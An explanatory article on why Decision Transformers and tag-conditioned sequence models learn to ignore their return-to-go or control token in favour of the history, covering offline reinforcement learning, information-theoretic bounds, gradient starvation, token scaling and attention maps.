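# Why conditional sequence models learn to ignore an input token in favour of context

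## What is a conditioning token, and what does it mean for a model to ignore it?

A sequence model is a neural network that predicts the next item of a sequence from the items before it. Language models predict words this way, and other sequence models predict the movements of a simulated robot or the moves of a video-game player. Developers often want to control what kind of output such a model produces. One method is to add an extra input, called a conditioning token, to every training example to describe the behaviour in that example. Users can then set the token when they run the model. The token can be a number, such as the score a game-playing program should reach, or a tag such as "high quality" in front of a text.

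The method sometimes fails even though the model predicts its training data accurately. The model relies on the rest of the sequence, so its output stays nearly the same whatever value the user gives the token. The main example is the Decision Transformer (DT), a 2021 model that learns to act from recordings of other agents.

### Learning from recorded behaviour

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a program that controls a robot or a game character, repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward until the episode ends. The sum of the rewards in an episode is its return. The agent picks actions using a rule called its policy, which ordinary reinforcement learning improves by trial and error.

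Offline reinforcement learning involves no trial and error. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines it as learning the best policy possible from a fixed dataset of recorded states, actions and rewards. This suits fields where experiments are expensive or dangerous. *Learning from the Test* (2026) lists healthcare, robotics and autonomous driving.

The policy that produced a recording is called its behaviour policy. It may be random exploration, a set of hand-written rules, a human expert or an agent from an earlier training run, and one dataset often contains several of these. The simulated-robot datasets in D4RL, a standard benchmark, deliberately include such mixtures. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes the "Medium" sets as a million timesteps from a policy that scores about a third as well as an expert. "Medium-Expert" adds a million timesteps from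 the expert. "Medium-Replay" holds the stored experience of an agent that was still learning, including its clumsy early attempts.

Behaviour cloning, the simplest offline method, trains a network to copy the recorded action in each state. If the data mixes good and bad trajectories, the network learns a blend of both. Discarding the bad trajectories avoids this but wastes data. In *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) proposed keeping all the data, because a trajectory with a low return is still a correct example of how to get that return. They labelled each recorded action with a measure of how well things went afterwards and trained the policy to predict the action from the state and the label. The user then supplies a high label to get good behaviour.

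### The Decision Transformer, step by step

Chen and colleagues built the same idea into a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They start from a trajectory of states $s_t$, actions $a_t$ and rewards $r_t$, and replace each reward with the return-to-go (RTG), the sum of rewards from that step to the end of the episode:

$$\hat{R}_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

They did this because they wanted actions to depend on the return still to come, and a list of past rewards would not provide that. The trajectory then becomes a sequence of triples:

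$$\dots, \; \hat{R}_t, s_t, a_t, \; \hat{R}_{t+1}, s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}, \; \dots$$

The network receives only the last $K$ timesteps, each with three tokens (RTG, state and action), or $3K$ tokens in total. For most of the Atari games in the paper, $K$ was 30, so the window held up to 90 tokens. A separate linear layer for each type of input turns the raw numbers into vectors of equal length. The network then adds a learned vector that encodes the timestep to each of that timestep's three vectors.

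The tokens then pass through layers of self-attention, where each position $i$ collects information as a weighted sum, $z_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$. Here $v_j$ is a "value" vector that the layer computes from token $j$, and the attention scores $\alpha_{ij}$ are nonnegative weights that sum to one. The condition $j \le i$, called the causal mask, prevents any position from receiving information from later ones. At the position of the current state $s_t$, the network therefore has the current RTG, the current state and everything earlier in the window, but not the action $a_t$, which it has to predict. The current state and the earlier states and actions make up the history. The question throughout is how much the history and the RTG tokens each contribute to the prediction.

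Training is plain supervised learning. The loss is the mean squared difference between predicted and recorded actions for continuous actions, such as the torques on a robot's joints, and cross-entropy for discrete ones, such as joystick moves. This loss doesn't penalise the model for behaviour that would miss the return in the token, so the model learns to use the RTG only as far as it helps to predict the recorded action. In 2019, Kumar and colleagues had already used a design that, in their words, "prevents the policy network from ignoring the input target values". They multiplied a learned encoding of the target into the network's intermediate layers instead of simply appending the target to the state.

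At test time the future rewards are not yet known, so the user supplies a target return. The program gives it to the model as the first RTG, executes the predicted action, subtracts the resulting reward from the RTG, and uses the remainder as the next RTG. This repeats until the episode ends. The actual return is the sum of the rewards the agent collected.

A short trajectory illustrates the bookkeeping. Its rewards, 2, −1, 3 and 4, come from an exercise in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026). The last column assumes that a user asks for a return of 5 and the agent still takes the same four steps.

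| Step | Reward | RTG in the training data | RTG at test time, target return 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | −1 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| After the end | | 0 | −3 |

The RTG goes up after step 2 because the reward there was negative. The final RTG is the target return minus the actual return, here 5 − 8 = −3, and it would be zero if the two matched.

Subtracting one RTG from the previous one gives the reward between them, so the RTG tokens also record past rewards. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* that this record can help prediction, since a sudden change in reward may mark an event that the states do not show. A model could use the tokens only for that purpose and ignore the target.

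When conditioning works, it can produce behaviour better than most of the data. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a search for the shortest path through a graph, where every step earns a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. They trained the model only on random walks, but it generated shortest paths when given the highest return possible from each node.

### The same idea with a tag

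Language models use a discrete version, called a control token. A developer puts a tag such as "high quality" or "low quality" in front of each training document and trains the model to predict the next word as usual. To get good text, the user starts with the "high quality" tag and lets the model continue. The tag corresponds to the RTG and the words so far to the history.

The two cases differ. Chen and colleagues note that work on controllable text mostly assumes a constant class, while the return signal in reinforcement learning changes over time. A tag is not updated after each word. Nothing tallies the quality of the text as it appears either, so somebody has to judge the output to find out whether the tag worked.

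### Three meanings of "ignore"

*Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (Tanaka, Abe and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a video game developer who wants computer opponents for players of every level, from beginner to expert. Retraining with a new reward function for each level is slow. Copies saved halfway through training are weaker players, but the developer can't tell how much weaker without testing them in the game. With a DT, the developer ought to be able to train one model and set the target return to suit each player.

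Suppose the slider does nothing. People would say that the model ignores the token, and they could mean any of these:

- The RTG tokens get little attention: their scores $\alpha_{ij}$ are small.
- With the history held fixed, changing the RTG hardly changes the predicted action.
- Over whole episodes, changing the target return hardly changes the actual return.

Low attention to a token does not establish that the token has little influence on the output. Tanaka and colleagues found low attention to the return-to-go (RTG) tokens in a trained Decision Transformer (DT) and inferred that the target return would have little influence on the action. That is a sensible hypothesis, but an attention score is a weight on a value vector, and the token's contribution depends on both. A score of 0.02 on a vector of length 50 contributes 1 unit, slightly more than a score of 0.98 on a vector of length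 1. Later layers can also amplify a small contribution.

High attention to a return-to-go (RTG) token doesn't guarantee that the model uses the target return. If the layer computes nearly the same value vector for an RTG of 20 as for one of 90, it passes on nearly the same information for both, even if the attention score is high. The network may also attend to the RTG tokens only to recover past rewards, which are the differences between consecutive RTGs. Changing the target doesn't affect these differences, because it adds the same amount to every RTG in the window. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) represents a change of target this way.

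The token's effect on actions can also differ from its effect on returns. Key-to-Door, one of the environments in the DT paper, has three rooms, and the agent gets a reward for reaching the door in the last room only if it picked up the key in the first. If the RTG affects only the action that picks up the key, its average effect on actions over the episode is tiny, yet the return goes from 0 to 1. In a graph with two equally short routes to the goal, the token could switch the agent from one route to the other, changing every action without changing the return.

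If the RTG tokens had exactly zero weight in every layer, they could not affect the action, and if they never affected the action, they could not affect the return. In real models the effects are small rather than zero, so the weight, the effect on the action and the effect on the return each need their own measurement.

Changing the RTG can clearly change the actual return without giving the user control over it. Wang and colleagues remark that a DT generally performs worse when the RTG is set far too high or far too low. Such a model responds to the RTG, but not by delivering the return it specifies. The game developer wants high return alignment, meaning that the actual return closely follows the target return as the target varies. Tanaka and colleagues measure return alignment by the average absolute difference between the two. They test seven equally spaced targets across the range of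 returns in the dataset, from the bottom 5% to the top 5%, and rescale them to run from 0 to 100.

Average error alone can be misleading. A policy that collected a return of 50 every time, whatever the target, would have an average error of about 28.6. A policy that followed each change of target exactly but always landed 30 points too high would have an error of 30. The policy that ignores the target has the lower error, so it helps to look at the whole curve of actual against target returns as well.

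### Why the failure is easy to miss

Benchmarks usually test a model with the slider at its high end. According to Wang and colleagues, people generally set the initial RTG above the highest theoretically possible return to push the model towards its best behaviour. Yang and Zhang also call very large RTGs a standard evaluation protocol. In the game example, suppose the opponent scores about 85 points whether the developer asks for 20, 50 or 90. A test with the target at 100 would show only that the opponent plays well, and beginners would be left to discover that it plays just as well when the target is low.

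A model can get a respectable score without a token. On the D4RL Medium datasets, where an expert would score 100, Chen and colleagues report 42.6, 67.6 and 74.0 for DT on three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker). Behaviour cloning, which has no RTG input, scored 43.1, 63.9 and 77.3. A single policy produced that data, so the token has little to select between, and the similar scores don't count against DT. On the more varied Medium-Replay data for Hopper, DT scored 82.7 and behaviour cloning 27.6. But someone who saw only the Medium scores could not tell whether DT used its token.

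Training a model to score higher can make it follow the target return less closely. Some later versions of DT add a Q-function, a learned estimate of the return that an action will lead to, and train the model towards actions with high estimates. Yang and Zhang observe that these versions reach competitive peak scores but often move towards the highest-valued actions regardless of the target. This problem is visible only when researchers vary the target. Chen and colleagues did this in 2021 and reported that actual returns followed the targets closely, but Yang and Zhang tested several DT variants across a range of targets and found large gaps between target and actual returns. On HalfCheetah, changing the target had almost no effect.

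The training loss doesn't reveal the problem either, since it measures only how well the model predicts recorded actions. Bista's troubleshooting table for DTs has separate entries for a model that "Ignores target return", for one that performs like behaviour cloning, and for poor results in use despite a low training loss. Some cases are caused by scaling. Programmers usually divide returns by a constant before feeding them in, and Bista warns that the model may ignore the scaled returns if the constant is too large. Rescaling would fix that, but it would not help where the history already makes the recorded action predictable, because there a model can come close to the lowest possible loss without using the RTG at all.

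## When does the history make the token redundant, and why does training then drop it?

When a dataset mixes recordings from several agents, a model predicts the next action better if it can tell which agent is acting, because an expert and a beginner move differently in the same state. The return-to-go (RTG) is one clue, since experts collect higher returns. The history is another, because it contains the agent's recent moves. If those moves already identify the agent, the RTG may add little, and a model that ignores it will predict almost as well as one that uses it.

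### The best possible prediction

Suppose that $K$ behaviour policies produced the data, and that policy $k$ picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi_k(a \mid s)$. Write $h$ for the history, which includes the current state, and $R$ for the RTG. With unlimited data and a large enough network, training would arrive at this prediction:

$$p(a \mid h, R) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(k \mid h, R)\; \pi_k(a \mid s)\; \frac{f(R \mid s, a, k)}{f(R \mid s, k)}$$

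The factor $p(k \mid h, R)$ is the probability that policy $k$ produced the recording, given everything the model receives. The factor $\pi_k(a \mid s)$ is the probability that policy $k$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. In the fraction, $f(R \mid s, k)$ is the probability (or density, for continuous returns) that policy $k$ collects a return of exactly $R$ from state $s$ onward, and $f(R \mid s, a, k)$ is the same quantity once the policy has taken action $a$. The fraction is above one when action $a$ makes $R$ more likely and below one when it makes $R$ less likely.

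The RTG therefore affects the prediction in two places. It helps to identify the policy, and it shifts the prediction towards the actions with which that policy tends to reach $R$. Bayes' rule splits the identification further:

$$p(k \mid h, R) \;\propto\; p(k \mid h)\, f(R \mid s, k)$$

Each action in the history multiplies the odds of one policy over another by the ratio of the probabilities they give that action. A long history can therefore build up overwhelming odds, while the return-to-go (RTG) multiplies them only once.

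A Decision Transformer (DT) also receives the earlier RTGs in its window, and *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) writes the DT's policy as conditioned on all of them. The earlier RTGs make little difference here because they add only a record of past rewards, which is itself redundant if the states and actions already determine those rewards.

With a single behaviour policy, the sum reduces to that policy times the fraction. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derived this form for all methods that predict actions from returns. Their result includes the DT because they count the past as part of the state. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, gave the same result for continuous returns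 and full histories.

In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, an agent chooses once between two actions, and the behaviour policy takes each half the time. With their free parameter set to 0.1, the safe action always returns 0.9, while the risky one returns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. If the user asks for a return of 1, the fraction is zero for the safe action, because it never returns exactly 1. The model therefore always takes the risky action and gets 0.1 on average. That is far below the target, but the token is not redundant, because redundancy depends only on whether the model responds to the token, and here it responds completely.

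### What the token is worth to the loss

For discrete actions, training minimises the cross-entropy loss. The lowest value it can reach is the conditional entropy of the action, a measure of how unpredictable the action remains once the model has its inputs. The usual unit is the nat. A fair coin toss has an entropy of about 0.69 nats, and an event with probability 0.9 has 0.33. Without the RTG the lowest loss is $H(a \mid h)$, and with it $H(a \mid h, R)$. The difference is the conditional mutual information between token and action:

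$$I(R; a \mid h) = H(a \mid h) - H(a \mid h, R)$$

This is exactly what a perfect model would lose by ignoring the token. It is an average over the data that weights each combination of history and token by how often it occurs.

For continuous actions, the DT minimises squared error and learns to predict an average action. The value of the token is then the mean squared distance between the best prediction with it and the best prediction without it. If an action component always lies between −1 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits this value to $2I$, so ignoring a token that carries little information adds little error here too. A token can even carry information without reducing the error at all. Suppose one policy always applies zero torque and another applies +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average is zero for both, so a token that identifies the policy does not reduce the squared error.

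The information can be small because the history predicts the token. A token that the model could have guessed can't tell it much, which gives the bound

$$I(R; a \mid h) \le H(R \mid h)$$

The bound applies to discrete tokens, so a continuous RTG has to be rounded first. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) and *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) both use it for robots whose camera image usually gives away the instruction. Xu and colleagues conclude that if $H(R \mid h)$ is at most $\varepsilon$, the best model without the token has a loss at most $\varepsilon$ higher than the best model with it. The history can also give away the RTG. In a game without randomness, a fixed strategy always produces the same remaining score from a given position, so anyone who recognises the strategy can work out the RTG.

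The history can also predict the action directly. If every recorded driver brakes at a red light, a label for the quality of the driver can't improve the prediction at that moment. For discrete actions the corresponding bound is

$$I(R; a \mid h) \le H(a \mid h)$$

Redundancy is possible even when both the token and the action remain uncertain. The history may settle which policy is acting, and the token may carry no further information about what that policy does next. Knowing both the policy and the token is at least as informative as knowing the token alone, so

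$$I(R; a \mid h) \le H(k \mid h) + I(R; a \mid h, k)$$

The term $H(k \mid h)$ is the remaining uncertainty about the policy, and $I(R; a \mid h, k)$ is the information the token adds about the action once the policy is known. The second term is zero if the return depends only on luck that the current action can't influence, because the fraction in the prediction formula is then always one. If both terms are small, the token is nearly redundant, however informative it would be without the history.

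### Two policies and a tag

A small example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Two policies are equally common in the data. At every step, the good policy moves right with probability 0.9 and the bad one with probability 0.1. Each recording is tagged "high" for the good policy or "low" for the bad one, and the tag is correct 95% of the time. Once the policy is known, the tag gives no further information about the actions.

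Before any action, the odds in favour of the good policy are 19 to 1 under a "high" tag and 1 to 19 under a "low" tag. Each move to the right multiplies these odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9, so two such moves under a "low" tag bring them to 81 to 19, a probability of 0.81. The best predicted probability of another move to the right is then 0.81 × 0.9 + 0.19 × 0.1 = 0.748. The table repeats the calculation for longer runs. Its last column shows how much extra loss a model has on recordings with that history if it ignores the tag.

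| Moves to the right so far | p(right), tag "high" | p(right), tag "low" | Difference | Extra loss without the tag (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.860 | 0.140 | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.895 | 0.357 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.899 | 0.748 | 0.15 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.900 | 0.880 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.9000 | 0.8997 | 0.0003 | 0.00000002 |

Two moves are enough to outweigh a tag that is right 95% of the time. As the tag's effect on the prediction shrinks, the extra loss from ignoring it shrinks faster, because for small effects that loss is proportional to the square of the effect.

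In this example, the uncertainty about the policy falls to 0.01 nats after three moves to the right. The tag and the action remain uncertain even when the policy is known. The tag is still wrong 5% of the time, which gives it an entropy of 0.20 nats, and the action has an entropy of 0.33 nats.

The table covers only unbroken runs. One move to the right and one to the left cancel out, making the tag worth as much as it was at the start. After two steps, 18% of recordings have one move each way. Averaged over all recordings, the tag's value therefore falls more slowly than in the table, from 0.29 nats at the start to 0.056 after two steps, 0.0075 after five and 0.0005 after ten. After ten steps, nearly nine-tenths of the remaining value comes from the 0.15% of recordings with exactly five moves each way.

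The tag also keeps its full value at the first step of every episode, when there is no history. A perfectly trained model would therefore use the tag almost only at the start and in ambiguous cases. Someone who changed the tag in the middle of a typical episode would conclude that the model ignores it, which is the correct behaviour at that point.

### When the token is the exact return

Unlike this tag, an RTG includes the reward from the current action. If the same two policies earn a reward of 1 for each move to the right and nothing for each move to the left, the RTG $r$ is the number of moves to the right in the $m$ remaining steps, including the current one.

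For a policy that moves right with probability $q$, the prediction formula gives

$$q \cdot \frac{\binom{m-1}{r-1} q^{\,r-1}(1-q)^{m-r}}{\binom{m}{r} q^{\,r}(1-q)^{m-r}} = \frac{r}{m}$$

Every $q$ cancels. If 30 of the next 100 moves, counting the current one, are to the right, the chance that the current move is to the right is 30%, whichever policy is acting. Here the history is redundant once the RTG is known, but the RTG still adds information however long the history is.

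But the RTG may still reduce the loss very little. Once the policy can be identified from the history, $r/m$ can be predicted to be close to $q$, and the RTG adds only information about chance deviations from that value. These deviations have a variance of $q(1-q)/m$, and for large $m$ the RTG reduces the expected loss on the next action by about $1/(2m)$ nats. With $q = 0.9$, the exact reduction is about 0.029 nats when 20 steps remain and 0.005 when 100 remain. At the last step it is the action's full entropy of 0.33 nats, because the RTG then equals the reward for the only move left. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, the RTG reduces the loss by about 3.7 nats in total, while the entropy of the actions is 325 nats. A model that predicts actions from the identified policy and ignores the RTG therefore has a loss only about 1% above the minimum.

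The correct response to a change in the RTG is still large. With 100 steps left, the good policy usually collects between 87 and 93, so within its recordings the RTG rarely moves the prediction by more than a few percentage points. But if a user asks for 30, the probability should drop from 0.9 to 0.3. The RTG can therefore add little information and still require a large response, whereas in the tag example both were small after a few steps. The recordings of a known policy contain almost no examples from which to learn this response.

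The whole dataset helps more, since the bad policy supplies many recordings with low returns. To use them, the network has to learn the rule $r/m$ from both policies and apply it to a history typical of the good one. It could instead learn to recognise the policy from the history and predict 0.9 or 0.1. Both solutions have almost the same loss, so which one the network learns depends on how training works.

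### Why a small gain may never be learned

Xu and colleagues conclude from their bound that training produces a policy that doesn't use the token, arguing that such a policy is simpler and almost as accurate. The bound alone doesn't establish this, because a model that uses the token still has a slightly lower loss, and an ideal training procedure would find that model.

Real datasets are finite, so chance variation can hide a small effect. To estimate how the tag affects the next action after a given history, a learner has to compare recordings with the same history but different tags. The sampling error shrinks to the size of the effect only after about $1/(2I)$ examples. In the worked example, that is around 5,000 recordings that begin with three moves to the right. For five moves it is nearly 30 million, far more than the million timesteps in a D4RL Medium dataset.

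A network doesn't learn about each history separately. It could learn from short and ambiguous histories how to combine evidence from the tag and the actions, then apply the same rule everywhere. Its response would then be correct even where being correct brings no measurable benefit in training. But where the effect is too small to detect, training doesn't correct a network that has learned some other rule.

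The order in which a network learns patterns can make it more likely to ignore the token. Theorists often study this order with the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a training step on one example changes a network's output on another. For extremely wide networks, the kernel hardly changes during training. The target function then splits into separate patterns, each with its own eigenvalue $\lambda$, and under squared error the unlearned part of a pattern shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ is the training time. If one pattern's eigenvalue is 100 times larger than another's and training ends when just under 1% of the faster pattern remains unlearned, about 95% of the slower one is still unlearned.

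In this account, the patterns don't compete, and the slow one would eventually be learned. With cross-entropy, however, a fast pattern can hold back a slow one. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases in which frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. The gradient from each example is proportional to the probability that the model assigns to wrong answers. If the history alone lets the model predict an action with near certainty, that example hardly changes the weights, including those through which the token acts.

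*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) proves that one feature starves another when the two differ in strength and overlap in the training examples. Here, "starves" means that strengthening one feature reduces the trained network's response to the other. The proof assumes a very wide network, two classes and a small penalty on large weights. The paper also reports an experiment in which a network with 500 hidden units was trained to separate two groups of points in a plane. The network used both coordinates when a straight line couldn't separate the groups. After a slight shift made such a line possible, it relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser did not change this.

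Gradient starvation fits the case where the history nearly determines the action, but it fits the two-policy example poorly. In that example, the model is wrong at least 10% of the time, so the gradients never die out, and noise swamps the tag's small contribution. The theorem also doesn't cover the squared-error loss that the DT uses for continuous actions.

How much a network relies on a feature depends on how easily it can extract the feature, as well as on how reliably the feature indicates the right label. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call these availability and predictivity. They generated data from two hidden quantities, with predictivities of 85% and 90%, and made the less predictive one more available by scaling it up. When its scale was 64 times larger than the other's, networks relied on it more than the statistically optimal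 classifier would, so the information in the data can't explain the excess. The bias grew with the number of layers. In images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, a standard vision network likewise favoured the larger shape, even when its colour was the less reliable guide to the label.

These results don't show that the history always has the advantage. Hermann and colleagues count repetition as a form of availability, and a policy's habits recur at every step, as does the RTG, while a control tag appears only once. They also predicted, and found in experiments, that a feature is less available if a network has to undo a complicated transformation to recover it. By that standard, an RTG given as a plain number should be easier to use than a policy that the network has to infer from a series of moves. Which is easier will depend on the dataset. When successive actions are nearly identical,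 for instance, copying the last one may be easier than using either.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied training sets in which most examples share a misleading feature. In one of their datasets, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. For linear networks, they proved that the majority feature has a larger eigenvalue, so the network learns it faster. The feature also retains more influence after training converges under squared error. They found similar behaviour in nonlinear networks. Penalising large outputs, which Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed as a remedy for gradient starvation, did not remove the bias in this analysis.

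Suppose their formula is applied to four groups of examples with perpendicular centres at distance 1 from the origin. Two majority groups each hold 47.5% of the data, and two minority groups each hold 2.5%. If the variance within the groups is 1, the majority features get weights of 0.32 and the minority features get weights of 0.024. If the variance is close to zero, all four weights are nearly equal. In a dataset for a DT, the minority groups would be the recordings in which the token and the history imply different actions. Noise in the behaviour would then make the network follow the history even where it should follow the token.

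That application is an inference, because Pezeshki, Hermann, Lim and their colleagues studied classifiers, mostly of images or artificial points, and their proofs cover simplified networks. They describe mechanisms that could prevent a DT from learning a useful but weak dependence on its token. Showing that one of these mechanisms operates in a particular DT would require a test that changes the token's availability while keeping the information fixed.

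### How the scale of the token matters

Scale is the easiest aspect of availability to change. The DT divides the RTG by a constant $c$ and passes the result through a linear layer, which computes $w \cdot (R/c) + b$ for each component of the token's vector. One step of gradient descent changes $w$ by an amount proportional to $R/c$. The layer multiplies that change by $R/c$ again, so learning speed is proportional to the square of the scaled input. A constant ten times larger therefore makes learning through $w$ a hundred times slower. The Adam optimiser adjusts the step size for each weight, which brings the slowdown closer to tenfold.

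This gives a reason for Bista's warning about constants that are too large. The spread of the returns matters more than their size. If the RTGs at some stage of an episode lie between 2,900 and 3,100, dividing by 1,000 gives inputs between 2.9 and 3.1. The bias $b$ can account for the common value of 3, so only a difference of up to 0.1 in either direction distinguishes a good recording from a bad one.

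Very large inputs cause a different problem if the network squashes them into a fixed range. Tian and Chen (2025), in *Unified token representations for sequential decision models*, convert the RTG into a vector of, for example, 32 numbers and pass each through a sigmoid, a function that levels off at 0 and 1. With a weight of 3, inputs of 2 and 3 become almost indistinguishable, at 0.998 and 0.9999. With a weight of 0.3, they become 0.65 and 0.71. Tian and Chen argue that mixing large and small weights keeps some components sensitive even when returns are large.

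However, a better scale can't add information. In the two-policy example, the best prediction after five moves to the right would hardly depend on the tag even if the tag were a hundred times larger.

### What happens when the target conflicts with the history

At test time the user can combine any token with any history. Suppose the tag in the two-policy example is never wrong. After five moves to the right, the best prediction for the probability of another move right is still 0.9 with the tag "high" and 0.1 with "low", because the tag identifies the policy whatever the history. But only five recordings in a million combine five moves to the right with a "low" tag, so a model that ignores the tag after such a history loses only 0.00003 nats. Two networks could therefore have almost the same training loss even if one uses the tag here and the other ignores it. If a user let the agent play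 well for five steps and then switched the tag to "low", the two networks would behave in opposite ways.

Yang and Zhang describe the ideal DT as a family of policies, one for each target return. The training loss constrains the policy for a target only where the data contain that target with the current history. If a user asks for a return of 150 with 100 steps left in the game where each move to the right earns 1, the formula $r/m$ gives an impossible probability of 1.5, and the original fraction is zero divided by zero. Wachi and colleagues note this limitation and apply their version of the formula only where it is well defined. A neural network still produces an action, which depends on how its architecture and learned weights extrapolate.

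Requests for returns outside the training data are routine. Wang and colleagues describe the usual starting return-to-go (RTG) as higher than any possible return, so the request is outside the data from the first step. The target may also become impossible later, if the agent falls behind and has too much reward left to collect in the remaining steps.

The theory of Brandfonbrener and colleagues shows how much depends on this coverage. They bound the return that a trained policy can lose, compared with the ideal prediction, by

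$$\frac{C}{\alpha}\, T^2 \sqrt{2L}$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, and $L$ is the average prediction error in nats above the unavoidable minimum. $C$ measures how much more often the ideal policy visits some states than the data do. The crucial quantity, $\alpha$, is the smallest probability, over all states, of seeing the requested return from that state in the data. A DT's state includes the history, so a single conflicting history can make $\alpha$ tiny. With $T = 10$, $C = 1$ and an $\alpha$ of 1 in 59,000, $L$ would have to be below about $1.4 \times 10^{-12}$ nats for the bound to guarantee anything.

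A weak guarantee doesn't prove that a model will fail, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues also constructed an example in which learning is hard, using a deterministic environment with four states. To make the model prefer the better first action, the user has to ask for a return that the behaviour policy almost never collects. Learning the right response takes on the order of $10^{T/2}$ recordings for a task of $T$ steps, or ten billion for 20 steps. They add that a model limited to a small, well-structured class of policies might learn from low returns how to act for high ones. For example, a network could do this if it found the rule $r/m$.

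Some developers keep the requested return close to what the data support. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (2025) describes a system for sending notifications and warns that a target outside a reasonable range can lead to returns very different from the one requested. The system's designers train the model to predict a chosen quantile of the RTG from the data and use that prediction as the target at each step. This avoids conflicts with the history, but the user can no longer request a return that the history makes unlikely.

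Wachi and colleagues measured the response in trained constrained decision transformers, a related type of model that also takes a target for the total safety cost of an episode. They held the target return fixed and varied the target cost. In some tasks the agents exceeded the target cost, in others they stayed far below it, and in others they did both at different targets. The gap between actual and target cost varied with the task and with the particular trained model.

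## What do attention maps show?

Because the training loss can't show whether a Decision Transformer (DT) uses its return-to-go (RTG), some researchers have looked at its attention scores, usually by plotting them as a map. Each row is a position that collects information, each column is a token that supplies it, and the brightness of a cell gives the score. Chen and colleagues used a map as evidence in the original DT paper, for the Key-to-Door task. Later work has used maps as part of the evidence for the claim that DTs neglect the return.

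### How tokens compete for attention

In each layer, the network multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The score that position $i$ gives to token $j$ depends on how well the query at $i$ matches the key at $j$:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l)}$$

Most implementations divide the products $q_i \cdot k_j$ by a constant to keep them from getting too large. The softmax then exponentiates them, which makes every score positive, and divides each by its row's total, so the scores in a row sum to one.

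Because of that division, one token can lose attention when another gains it. With a window of 20 timesteps, the position of the current state collects information from 59 tokens: 20 RTGs, 20 states (including itself) and 19 actions. If all the keys match the query equally well, each token gets 1.7% of the attention and the RTGs together get 34%. If training then raises the query-key products for the states by 2 and leaves the others unchanged, the states get 79% and the RTGs 11%. The current RTG's share drops to 0.5%, although its query-key product hasn't changed.

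A layer can run several sets of queries, keys and values in parallel. Each set is called a head and has its own scores, which sum to one. The usual DT for simulated robots has three layers with one head each.

### Three maps of trained DTs

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decision ConvFormer*, plotted the first layer's attention in a DT trained on the Medium dataset for Hopper, a one-legged robot, with a window of 20 timesteps. Attention from every position reached back to the start of the window, filling the lower triangle that the causal mask leaves open. The RTG columns, which appear at regular intervals, had lower scores.

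Kim and colleagues mentioned the dips only in passing because they were concerned with the filled triangle. In Hopper, the next state depends only on the current state and action, so they expected attention to concentrate on the most recent tokens. They then trained a second model without queries and keys, in which the attention scores were learned directly and were the same for every input. The learned scores were concentrated in a narrow band along the diagonal, and the model performed far better than the DT. Kim and colleagues concluded that the filled triangle is an artefact of how a DT computes its scores.

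Their argument holds for the robot's physics, but wide attention may still help a DT identify which policy is acting when the data mix several. Older tokens also seem to have helped somewhat on Hopper. When Kim and colleagues shortened the DT's window from 20 timesteps to 2, its average score on the Medium and Medium-Replay data fell from 77.0 to 72.5.

The dips are weak evidence of a fault, because a model that used its inputs optimally might also give the RTGs low attention scores on single-policy data like these.

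Tanaka and colleagues chose a better dataset for the question, Medium-Replay for the four-legged Ant, which contains trajectories with a wide range of returns. Like Kim and colleagues, they used the first layer. They took the attention scores from the current state's position, where the DT predicts the action, and averaged them over episodes. Most of the attention went to states and very little to RTGs. The model's behaviour also suggested that it made little use of RTGs. Whatever the target return, the RTG fed to the DT declined almost linearly during the episode and ended far below zero, which means that the agent overshot the target.

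In January 2026, *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* compared attention maps with and without RTGs in the sequence, for Hopper and HalfCheetah. The maps average attention over the first 1,000 steps of running each model with a 30-timestep window, but the paper does not specify the layer. The DT's attention was scattered across the window. The redesigned model keeps RTGs out of the transformer and applies only the latest one, just before predicting the action. Its attention lay closer to the diagonal, and it scored about 10% higher than the DT across nine datasets. The paper attributes the higher score to more efficient attention once the redundant RTGs are removed.

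### Does competition starve the return signal?

To explain their map, Tanaka and colleagues hypothesize that states and actions compete with the RTGs for attention. When states and actions receive most of it, the vector from which the DT predicts the action contains little information about the target return, so the action hardly depends on that return.

The formula for attention scores may explain why models learn to ignore the RTG token. If the product $q_i \cdot k_j$ increases slightly, the score $\alpha_{ij}$ changes at a rate of $\alpha_{ij}(1-\alpha_{ij})$, which is 0.25 for a score of 0.5 but only about 0.005 for a score of 0.005. The gradient that reaches the value matrix through a token is also proportional to the token's score. If the RTG token lost attention early in training, the model would therefore be slow to learn to use it, even if it carried useful information.

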